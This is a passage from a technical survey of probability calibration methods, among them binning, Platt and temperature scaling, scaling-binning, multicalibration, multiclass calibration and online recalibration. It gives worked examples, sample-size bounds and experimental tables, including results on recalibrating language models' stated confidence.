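| 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
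| 0.8 to 1 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |

On the calibration set, the bin averages reduce the squared error by 0.0041, Platt scaling by 0.0011 and temperature scaling by only 0.0001. Platt scaling predicts 67 positives in the second bin, but there are 90, a gap of more than three standard deviations, so chance is unlikely to explain its misses. Temperature scaling hardly changes the predictor's scores because they are too high in some bins and too low in others, and a single temperature cannot correct both.

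We can estimate how many examples a grid needs to become more accurate than a fitted curve. For a nearly calibrated predictor with evenly spread scores, the cube-root rule gives a grid whose squared distance to the calibration curve is about 0.25/n^(2/3). If the best Platt curve differs from the true frequency by 0.03 on a typical input, the grid is more accurate from about 4,000 examples. If the difference is only 0.01, it takes about 120,000. The credit experiment is consistent with this pattern. Scaling-binning, which starts from a fitted curve, was nearly the best method with 1,000 examples but did worse than equal-count bins with 7,000.

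*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) recommends Platt scaling for support vector machines and boosted trees, whose scores tend to have the S-shaped distortion that the formula corrects.

Platt scaling also keeps the order of the scores whenever a is positive, so it creates no ties. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) found a positive slope in all 22 combinations of model and task that it studied. Platt scaling can still change decisions, because a score just above 0.5 can end up below it if b is not zero. Temperature scaling never does this, so it is attractive when the predictor's yes-or-no answers should stay the same. More flexible formulas lose this advantage. Kirscher, Kahl and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation*, note that such formulas can overfit small calibration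 sets and make the classifier less accurate.

### Were the curves as good as reported?

A fitted curve gives a continuous range of outputs, so its calibration error is hard to measure. Kumar and colleagues tested this with an image classifier that had 64.3 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They used 20,000 validation images to fit Platt scaling, 5,000 to choose equal-count test bins and 25,000 to measure the error. The usual 15 test bins missed at least half of the error. Results were similar on CIFAR-10, a smaller image collection.

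Noise also raises a plain binned estimate as the number of bins grows, so a rise is evidence of hidden error only to the extent that it exceeds the rise expected from noise. Kumar and colleagues also prove that for any set of test bins, some population has a binned error of zero and a true error of at least 0.49.

In a related objection, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2025) argue in *h-calibration* that methods based on bins overfit to one binning scheme, since zero error under one set of bins does not imply a small error under another. This is a fair objection to training a continuous predictor to minimise a binned error, and to shifting scores within bins. It does not apply to rounding and correcting, because the outputs then take only a few values, which can be tested without further binning. Huang, Cao and colleagues also object that many binning methods can reduce accuracy, and this does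 apply to a grid when a bin contains scores on both sides of 0.5.

### Scaling-binning

Kumar and colleagues combine the two approaches so that the curve reduces the noise and the bins make the error measurable. They divide the calibration set into three parts:

1. On the first part, fit a curve such as Platt's to the labels.
2. On the second part, choose bins that each hold the same number of the curve's outputs.
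3. On the third part, average the curve's outputs in each bin, and predict that average for every input in the bin.

Histogram binning would average the labels in step 3 instead of the curve's outputs. Labels are 0 or 1 and have a variance of up to ¼, whereas the curve's outputs in a bin of width 0.01 have a variance of at most 0.000025. The averages of the curve's outputs are therefore very precise even with few examples. Only step 1 uses labels, so steps 2 and 3 could use unlabelled inputs from the same population.

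Up to constants and logarithmic factors, histogram binning needs B/ε² examples to reach a calibration error of ε, and scaling-binning needs 1/ε² + B. With 100 bins and ε = 0.05, histogram binning needs 40,000 examples and scaling-binning needs 500. However, the scaling-binning theorem bounds the squared calibration error by twice that of the best curve in the chosen family, plus ε². If the family is Platt curves and none of them fits, the first term does not shrink with more data.

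On CIFAR-10, Kumar and colleagues recalibrated each of the ten classes separately with 1,000 images. With 100 bins per class, scaling-binning had a 35 percent lower calibration error than histogram binning. On ImageNet, its calibration error for the top prediction was five times lower. When they required a calibration error of at most 0.02 on CIFAR-10, scaling-binning could use more bins and had a 9 percent lower squared error.

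These settings put histogram binning at a disadvantage, because a hundred equal-count bins on 1,000 images leave ten images per bin, while the cube-root rule would suggest about ten bins. In the synthetic tests, the squared calibration error of histogram binning grew almost in proportion to the number of bins B, while that of scaling-binning hardly changed. Scaling-binning's advantage is therefore greatest for users who need many distinct predictions from few labels. In the credit experiment, the curve was fitted to a fixed set of 5,000 records, so a larger calibration set could not improve its fit. This probably explains why equal-count bins overtook scaling-binning there.

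### Evidence from language models

Language models can state their confidence in an answer, but the numbers are often far too high. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) compares four corrections of these numbers on small open models, as baselines for a method that alters the model's internal workings. It fits each correction to half of the answers and tests it on the other half. The table shows the calibration error on question-answering datasets, measured with ten bins.

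| Correction | Llama-3.2-3B on PopQA | Llama-3.2-3B on NQOpen | Llama-3.2-3B on MMLU | Qwen2.5-3B on NQOpen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.568 | 0.507 | 0.176 | 0.555 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.302 | 0.245 | 0.021 | 0.304 |
| Platt scaling | 0.008 | 0.036 | 0.026 | 0.016 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.075 | 0.057 | 0.078 | 0.054 |
| Histogram binning | 0.147 | 0.191 | 0.232 | 0.033 |

Platt scaling has the lowest error on three of the four pairs of model and dataset and is close to the lowest on the fourth. Temperature scaling does badly on the same three pairs, probably because it can lower a confidence of 0.95 towards 0.5 but never below it. If a model is right on 20 percent of questions and its confidence is always above 0.5, temperature scaling leaves an error of at least 0.3. Platt scaling can lower these confidences below 0.5 because it has an intercept.

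Histogram binning performs surprisingly poorly, and on MMLU it increases the error. Sampling noise is unlikely to explain all of this unless the samples were small. With ten bins, noise in the corrections and the test labels together should produce a measured error of 0.147 only if each half has about 230 answers or fewer. Models also tend to repeat a few round numbers, and many tied scores can make it hard to place equal-count edges correctly. The table is therefore weak evidence against binning itself.

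It also doesn't measure sharpness, so Platt scaling may have mostly learned the base rate. None of the corrections changes the answers, so the model's accuracy stays the same.

Crowded scores are a particular problem for a uniform grid. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* reports one group of decisions with a median confidence of 0.999. Even a grid of 100 bins would put more than half of that group into its last bin and give them all the same prediction. Temperature scaling spread the middle 80 percent of the group between 0.41 and 0.93, because it uses the probabilities of all the options when there are several, not just the highest. Equal-count bins and isotonic regression can separate the crowded scores, but only as finely as the number of labels allows. The paper also fits Platt scaling with a penalty that pulls the slope a towards 1 and the intercept b towards 0, the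 values that leave the scores unchanged. This penalty serves the same purpose as shrinking the corrections on a grid.

### Choosing between the methods

The number of labels, the spread of the scores and the need for a guarantee decide most cases.

| Method | When it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform grid | Scores are well spread, and users want fixed bins that stay comparable when new labels arrive | Sparse bins have noisy corrections, and crowded bins lose distinctions |
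| Equal-count bins | Scores are clustered, or every prediction needs a guarantee | Bins are wide where scores are rare |
| Isotonic regression | There are thousands of labels, the scores rank inputs well, and nobody wants to choose B | Small groups at the ends give extreme predictions |
| Platt scaling | There are at most a few hundred labels, or the base rate has changed | A wrong shape leaves an error that more data cannot remove |
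| Temperature scaling | Labels are very scarce, and yes-or-no decisions must not change | It cannot move a score across 0.5 |
| Scaling-binning | Labels are few, but users need many distinct predictions and a testable error | It inherits the error of the fitted curve |

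## Repeated corrections for subgroups, several classes and live predictions

All of these methods except the multiclass version of temperature scaling use only the score, so inputs with the same score get the same prediction even when other information distinguishes them. Suppose the five-bin example concerns a disease, and 100 of the 250 patients in the second bin are over 65. If 54 of these older patients and 36 of the 150 younger ones have the disease, the frequency in the bin is 90/250 = 0.36, which equals the corrected prediction. But this prediction is 0.18 too low for the older patients and 0.12 too high for the younger ones.

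### Calibration within every group

*Multicalibration* (Hebert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2018) proposed a stronger requirement for the sake of fairness, because a predictor can be calibrated for the whole population and still be unfair to part of it. A predictor is multicalibrated for a chosen list of groups, which may overlap, if the true frequency of label 1 is v among the members of each group who receive a prediction v, for every v.

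A single pass over the bins cannot achieve this, so the method is a loop:

1. For each group and each prediction value, compute the mean residual of the inputs in the group that receive that prediction.
2. Find a combination with a large mean residual that also covers enough inputs.
3. Add the mean residual to the prediction for those inputs only.
4. Repeat until no such combination remains.

We return to the second bin, now with three groups on the list, which are everyone, patients over 65, and smokers. In this example, the disease affects 30 of the 50 older smokers, 24 of the 50 older non-smokers, 18 of the 50 younger smokers and 18 of the 100 younger non-smokers. If the loop always makes the correction that lowers squared error the most, it takes six steps. The last column is the fall in squared error over all 1,000 examples.

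| Step | Patients corrected | Number | Old prediction | New prediction | Fall in squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Over 65 | 100 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.00324 |
| 2 | Everyone still at 0.36 | 150 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.00216 |
| 3 | Smokers at 0.24 | 50 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.00072 |
| 4 | Everyone still at 0.24 | 100 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.00036 |
| 5 | Smokers at 0.54 | 50 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.00018 |
| 6 | Everyone still at 0.54 | 50 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.00018 |

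Step 2 changes the prediction for younger smokers from 0.36, which was right, to 0.24. Step 3 then moves it back. If corrections can undo earlier ones like this, the loop might go on forever.

Squared error limits how many corrections the loop can make. Suppose a correction applies to a share P of all inputs, which share the prediction v and have mean residual r. As in a single pass over the grid, adding r to their prediction lowers their mean squared error by r², and nothing changes for other inputs. The mean squared error over all inputs therefore falls by P × r². If the loop only makes corrections for which P × r² is at least τ, each one lowers this error by at least τ. The error starts at 1 or less and cannot go below 0, so the loop makes at most 1/τ corrections.

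The finished predictor is the original one plus the list of corrections, which are applied in order to each new patient's score. The hospital therefore needs to know each patient's age and smoking status, which it would not need for a correction based on the score alone.

The threshold τ also protects against noise. The last two corrections in the table are 0.06 each, which is less than the standard error of about 0.07 with 50 examples, so a real hospital should stop before making them.

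*Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) uses the same greedy rule, which it calls iterative grouped histogram binning, to estimate how reliable a language model's answers are. It describes the possible corrections as a tree, since each correction determines which ones are available next.

### Rounding back to the grid

The loop turned one prediction value into four. A long run can split the predictions into so many values that each has only a few labels. Rounding every corrected prediction back to the grid prevents this but undoes part of the gain from each correction.

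*Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness* (2022) shows that the loop still stops. The loop sums P × r² over all the prediction values for each group and continues as long as some group's total is at least α. It rounds to multiples of α.

1. There are 1/α + 1 grid values, so if a group's total is at least α, one of its terms is at least α²/(1 + α), which is at least α²/2.
2. Correcting that term lowers the squared error by at least α²/2.
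3. Rounding moves the new prediction by at most α/2 from the average label, which raises the squared error by at most α²/4.

The net fall is at least α²/4 per round, so there are at most 4/α² rounds. With α = 0.01, which allows a typical gap of 0.1 for the population as a whole, the limit is 40,000 rounds. The procedure reaches this limit only if every correction is as small as the rule allows.

Rounding also groups inputs that reached the same grid value through different sequences of updates, so the group's mean residual can be large again. The loop corrects this as it would any other violation.

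### Regression on each level set

When the list of groups is long, searching it for violations is slow. Globus-Harris and colleagues replace the search with ordinary regression. They start with a class of functions of the input, such as straight lines or small decision trees, and repeat two steps:

1. For each grid value v, take the examples whose current prediction is v (a *level set*) and find the function in the class that predicts their labels with the lowest squared error.
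2. Use that function's outputs as the new predictions for the level set, and round them to the grid.

They stop when a pass no longer lowers the squared error by much.

This works because violations of multicalibration are equivalent to possible improvements in squared error. Suppose some function h in the class has an average product h(x) × (y − v) of at least a on a level set. Then v + ηh, for a suitable η, lowers the squared error there by at least a² divided by the average of h². For example, let h be 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else. If the group makes up a share p of the level set and has mean residual r, then a = p × r and the average of h² is p, so the gain is p × r², the same as in the loop. Conversely, if the predictor is calibrated and some h in the class has a squared error lower by a on a level set, the average of h(x) × (y − v) there is at least a/2. A calibrated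 predictor is therefore multicalibrated for the class exactly when no function in the class can improve any level set.

The procedure is a form of *boosting*, which builds an accurate predictor out of many weak ones. It approaches the best possible predictor if, wherever the true frequency varies, some function in the class does better than a constant. Without a condition of this kind, a multicalibrated predictor can be inaccurate. For example, if the groups are random subsets of the population, a constant prediction of the base rate is approximately multicalibrated.

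Rounding reduces the number of labels needed, and it can also affect the final calibration error. Regression outputs are continuous, so without rounding most level sets would soon contain a single example. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) constructs a population in which an idealised boosting loop that fits straight lines and never rounds ends with a large calibration error.

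### How many examples subgroups require

The loop chooses each correction after seeing the results of earlier ones, so the labels it reuses are no longer independent of the sets it averages over. Drawing a fresh sample for each of the t steps avoids this problem but multiplies the data needed by t. Techniques from *differential privacy*, which limit how much any one example can influence the computed averages, reduce that factor to about √t.

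*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* establishes how few examples the best possible method needs. It defines a group's error as the sum of |r| × P over the prediction values, where P is again a share of the whole population, and the overall error as the largest group error. Once the number of groups grows with 1/ε, even as slowly as a power of log(1/ε), order ε⁻³ examples are necessary and sufficient for an overall error of at most ε, up to logarithmic factors.

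The sample size is much smaller when the number of groups stays fixed. With three groups, every input has one of at most eight membership patterns, and a predictor that outputs the average label for each pattern needs on the order of ε⁻² examples. This predictor ignores the original scores, as a constant predictor does for ordinary calibration. With 20 groups there can be about a million patterns, so this method is no longer useful.

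The proof that ε⁻³ examples are necessary uses about m = 1/ε kinds of input, whose true frequencies increase in steps. Each step is shifted up or down by an amount of order 1/m. The groups are chosen so that any multicalibrated predictor must be accurate for most kinds of input, so its predictions reveal the directions of the shifts. Detecting one shift takes order m² labels, and there are m shifts, so the total is of order m³, or ε⁻³.

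The sufficient sample size comes from a randomised method that runs a live forecaster through the examples one at a time, saves the prediction rule used at each step, and applies one of the saved rules, chosen at random, to each new input. This sample size grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, so going from 10 groups to 1,000 triples it.

Converted to the same error measure, the proven upper bounds on the number of examples needed are of order ε⁻⁷ for the original algorithm of Hebert-Johnson and colleagues, ε⁻¹⁰ for level-set boosting, and ε⁻⁴ for randomised methods from 2022. The methods may do much better on real data.

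The guarantee is weak for small groups because the error weights each group's gap by its share of the whole population. A group with 5 percent of the inputs can't have an error above 0.05, however wrong its predictions are. To guarantee an average gap of at most 0.05 within such a group, ε has to be 0.0025, which makes the sample size given by the formula 8,000 times as large as for ε = 0.05.

An easier goal is the calibrated multiaccuracy of Gopalan and colleagues. The predictor must be calibrated for the population as a whole, but each group's residuals only have to average about zero across all bins combined. In the example, predictions for older patients could still be too low in one bin and too high in another.

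### Several classes

A classifier with K classes outputs K probabilities that sum to 1. The grid extends naturally to this case by rounding every probability down. With steps of 0.1, the output (0.57, 0.28, 0.15) goes into the cell (0.5, 0.2, 0.1). Full calibration means that, among the inputs in each cell, every class occurs as often as predicted.

If each probability is rounded down to one of 11 values, the grid has 11^K cells. Most of these cells are impossible, because the probabilities in a cell like (0.9, 0.8, 0.7) add up to more than 1. Bairaktari and Nguyen show that, with steps of 1/λ, valid outputs fall into at most C(λ + K, K) cells, the number of ways to choose K things from λ + K.

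| Classes | Cells in the full grid | Upper limit on cells that valid outputs reach |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,331 | 286 |
| 10 | 2.6 × 10¹⁰ | 184,756 |
| 100 | 1.4 × 10¹⁰⁴ | 4.7 × 10¹³ |

A calibration set of 10,000 examples occupies at most 10,000 cells. With ten classes, a classifier whose outputs spread over the grid would leave most cells empty and the rest with a few labels each. Sampling error builds up only in cells that receive inputs, so a classifier that is nearly always certain of one class would have less of it. In the worst case, though, for one natural measure of calibration, the number of examples needed just to test whether a classifier is perfectly calibrated grows exponentially with the number of classes K.

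Multicalibration also needs more examples when predictions have several components. In *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties*, Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026) cite an exponent of d + 2 in 1/ε for averages with d components. The frequencies of K classes have K − 1 free components, which suggests order ε^−(K+1) examples. This gives the familiar ε⁻³ for two classes and ε⁻¹¹ for ten.

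Bairaktari and Nguyen avoid the explosion by combining errors differently. For each cell and class, they multiply the absolute value of the mean residual by the cell's share of the inputs. They raise these weighted errors to a power p, sum them, and take the p-th root. With p = 1, this gives the ordinary calibration error, summed over classes. As p grows, it approaches the largest weighted error.

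Rare cells contribute little to the sum when p is above 1. The absolute residuals of a cell's classes add up to at most 2, so a cell with share P contributes at most 2P^p. If every rare cell has a share below β, together they contribute at most 2β^(p−1). For p = 2 and a target of ε = 0.1, setting 2β = ε² gives β = 0.005. At most 200 cells can have a share of 0.005 or more, whatever the number of classes. With p = 1 the bound is 2 however small β is, so the argument fails.

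The algorithm then works on the large cells:

1. Put each input in a cell according to the original output, and keep the large cells.
2. Find a group of cells and a class with a large error, estimate the frequency of that class in the group, and put the estimate in place of the predicted probability.
3. Replace the result with the nearest set of probabilities that sums to 1.
4. If the new output rounds to the same cell as another group's output, merge the two groups. Both get the prediction of the group with the larger estimated share, and the algorithm estimates the merged group's error again.
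5. Repeat until no large error remains.

Step 3 can introduce an error in a class that was already right. Suppose a group's prediction is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and its true frequencies are (0.8, 0, 0.2). Correcting the first class gives (0.8, 0.3, 0.2), which sums to 1.3, and the nearest valid output is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). The third class was exact and is now off by 0.1. But the squared distance to the true frequencies falls from 0.18 to 0.09 after the correction and to 0.06 after the adjustment. As with subgroups, this decrease in squared error ensures that the process ends.

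Merging keeps the data requirement small. The algorithm uses its own estimates to decide which groups to merge, and a guarantee covering every possible combination of the 1/ε cells would take order ε⁻³ examples. But groups never split once merged. Bairaktari and Nguyen maintain running estimates for blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on cells, with a separate pool of examples for each block size. A group of five cells, for example, is a block of four plus a block of one. Blocks of the same size never overlap during the run, so each example in a pool counts towards only one block. Combined with differential privacy, this limits the extra data needed for reuse to a logarithmic factor.

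Ignoring logarithms, the algorithm takes about ε⁻² examples when only the largest error counts, 4ε⁻⁴ for p = 2 and 16ε⁻⁶ for p = 1.5. At ε = 0.1, that is 100, 40,000 and 16 million examples. For p = 2, the squared error rises by at most order ε²/2, again ignoring logarithms.

The weaker measure can miss serious failures. Suppose a classifier with 200 classes predicts each class for 0.5 percent of the inputs, always with probability 1, and the inputs that receive a given prediction all belong to one other class. The classifier is wrong every time, yet its error for p = 2 is √(200 × 2 × 0.005²) = 0.1, which meets the target.

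*Scalable Utility-Aware Multiclass Calibration* (2025) instead groups predictions by how useful they are to particular users. Each user's utility reduces the K probabilities to a single number, and intervals of that number replace the cells of the grid. A loop corrects the intervals with the largest error. Each step lowers the multiclass squared error, which is at most 2, by at least ε²/K, so the loop ends within 2K/ε² steps, or 2,000 for ten classes and ε = 0.1.

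### Labels that arrive one at a time

The corrections so far have come from a calibration set collected in advance. In weather forecasting or fraud detection, each outcome instead arrives soon after its prediction, and the relation between scores and outcomes may change over time.

The simplest live method keeps a count of forecasts and a sum of outcomes for each bin, and predicts the bin's average outcome so far. Foster and Hart call a version of this method calibeating. If the original forecasts take few distinct values, the method's squared error gets close to that of a forecaster who knew each bin's final average in advance and predicted it every time. But the running averages may not be calibrated themselves.

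*Optimal Recalibration of an Online Predictor* studies a stricter goal. In every round a forecast q arrives, the method announces its own prediction p, and then the label appears. The forecasts and labels may depend on everything that happened in earlier rounds, so they may come from an adversary. A method *recalibrates* the stream with parameters (ε, ε²) if, on average over its random choices, two things hold at the end:

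- the calibration error of its predictions is at most ε, comparing each prediction value with the average of the labels that actually followed it;
- its squared error is at most ε² above that of the original forecasts.

The predictor must randomize to stay calibrated against an adversary. An adversary who can work out the next prediction can choose label 1 whenever that prediction is below ½ and label 0 otherwise. Each predicted value then differs by at least ½ from the average label on the rounds where it is predicted.

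The method draws its predictions from a grid with spacing of order ε and tracks which grid values have been too high or too low so far. In each round it considers a weighted sum of the added calibration error and the added squared error. Sometimes a single grid value keeps this sum close to zero or below for both possible labels. If not, there are two neighbouring grid values, one for which the sum is too high only if the label is 1 and another for which it is too high only if the label is 0. Choosing randomly between them, with the right probabilities, keeps the expected sum small for both labels.

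The method starts with all the weight on squared error, then adjusts the weights on squared error and calibration error from round to round. After ε⁻³ rounds, this adjustment adds an error of order ε to calibration, where the target allows it, but not to squared error, which has a much tighter target of ε².

Volodymyr Kuleshov and Stefano Ermon introduced the problem in 2017 with a method that takes ε⁻⁸ rounds, and Princewill Okoroafor, Robert Kleinberg and Wen Sun followed in 2024 with one that takes ε⁻⁴. At ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, these earlier methods take 100 million and 10,000 rounds, and the new method takes 1,000. Its guarantee covers every proper loss with a bounded slope, which excludes the logarithmic loss. The new method can also start from several forecasters and compete with the best of them, with an extra term in its bound that grows with the logarithm of their number.

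### Why no live method can be faster

The matching lower bound uses the hard case described earlier, in which correct forecasts cycle through a grid between ¼ and ¾. For ε = 0.05, the grid has 11 forecast values. After a value has occurred L times, the mean of its labels differs from it by about 0.38/√L on average. Reducing this difference to 0.05 takes about 58 repetitions of each value, or about 640 rounds in total. For ε = 0.01, it takes about 74,000 rounds.

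A method can't reach the target much sooner by pooling forecasts, because pooling raises the squared error. Predicting ½ in every round, for example, lets all the labels be averaged together, but it raises the squared error by the variance of the forecasts. For the 11 values, that variance is 0.025, ten times the permitted ε² = 0.0025. The permitted increase lets a method move its predictions by only about ε on typical rounds, so it must still use on the order of 1/ε different values, each about 1/ε² times.

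The difficulty in live prediction comes entirely from chance fluctuations in the observed labels, which do not count as error on held-out data. The live bound therefore gives no lower limit on the size of a calibration set. The ε⁻³ bound for multicalibration does apply to new inputs, because in its hard case the learner does not know the true frequencies and has to discover them.

The need to keep the squared error low also makes live recalibration harder than live calibration alone. Foster and Vohra showed in 1998 that calibration alone is possible in ε⁻³ rounds, and a 2025 method needs slightly fewer. The lower bound rules out this improvement for recalibration.

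### Experiments on image streams

The experiments in *Optimal Recalibration of an Online Predictor* replay the same test images many times in random order. In the first, a neural network that is 89.6 percent accurate tells cats from dogs in 2,000 photographs over 200,000 rounds. From the halfway point, each label flips with probability 0.2, which makes the network overconfident. Overall, the calibration error was 0.154 for the raw forecasts, 0.058 for calibeating, 0.012 for recalibration, and 0.013 for calibeating followed by recalibration. Recalibration alone also lowered the squared error slightly, but its yes-or-no answers were right 78.6 percent of the time, against 82.4 percent for the combination. With the flips, the raw network should be right on about 81.7 percent of all rounds.

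The second experiment uses 10,000 photographs in 100 classes over a million rounds, and the labels do not change. The methods correct only the probability of the top class and then rescale the others, which the theory does not cover.

| Method | Squared error | Calibration error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw forecasts | 0.559 | 0.233 | 65.5% |
| Calibeating | 0.515 | 0.085 | 62.1% |
| Recalibration | 0.553 | 0.031 | 64.4% |
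| Calibeating, then recalibration | 0.512 | 0.066 | 63.5% |

(The squared errors are too large for a single yes-or-no forecast of this quality, so they are probably sums over all 100 classes.)

Recalibration gives the lowest calibration error, and the methods that include calibeating give the lowest squared error. Accuracy falls in every case because a correction can change which class has the highest probability. If the top two probabilities are 0.40 and 0.35, lowering the first to 0.30 and rescaling the rest raises the second to 0.41.

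Neither stream is adversarial, and both repeat a fixed set of photographs 100 times, so they are much easier than the worst case the theorem covers.
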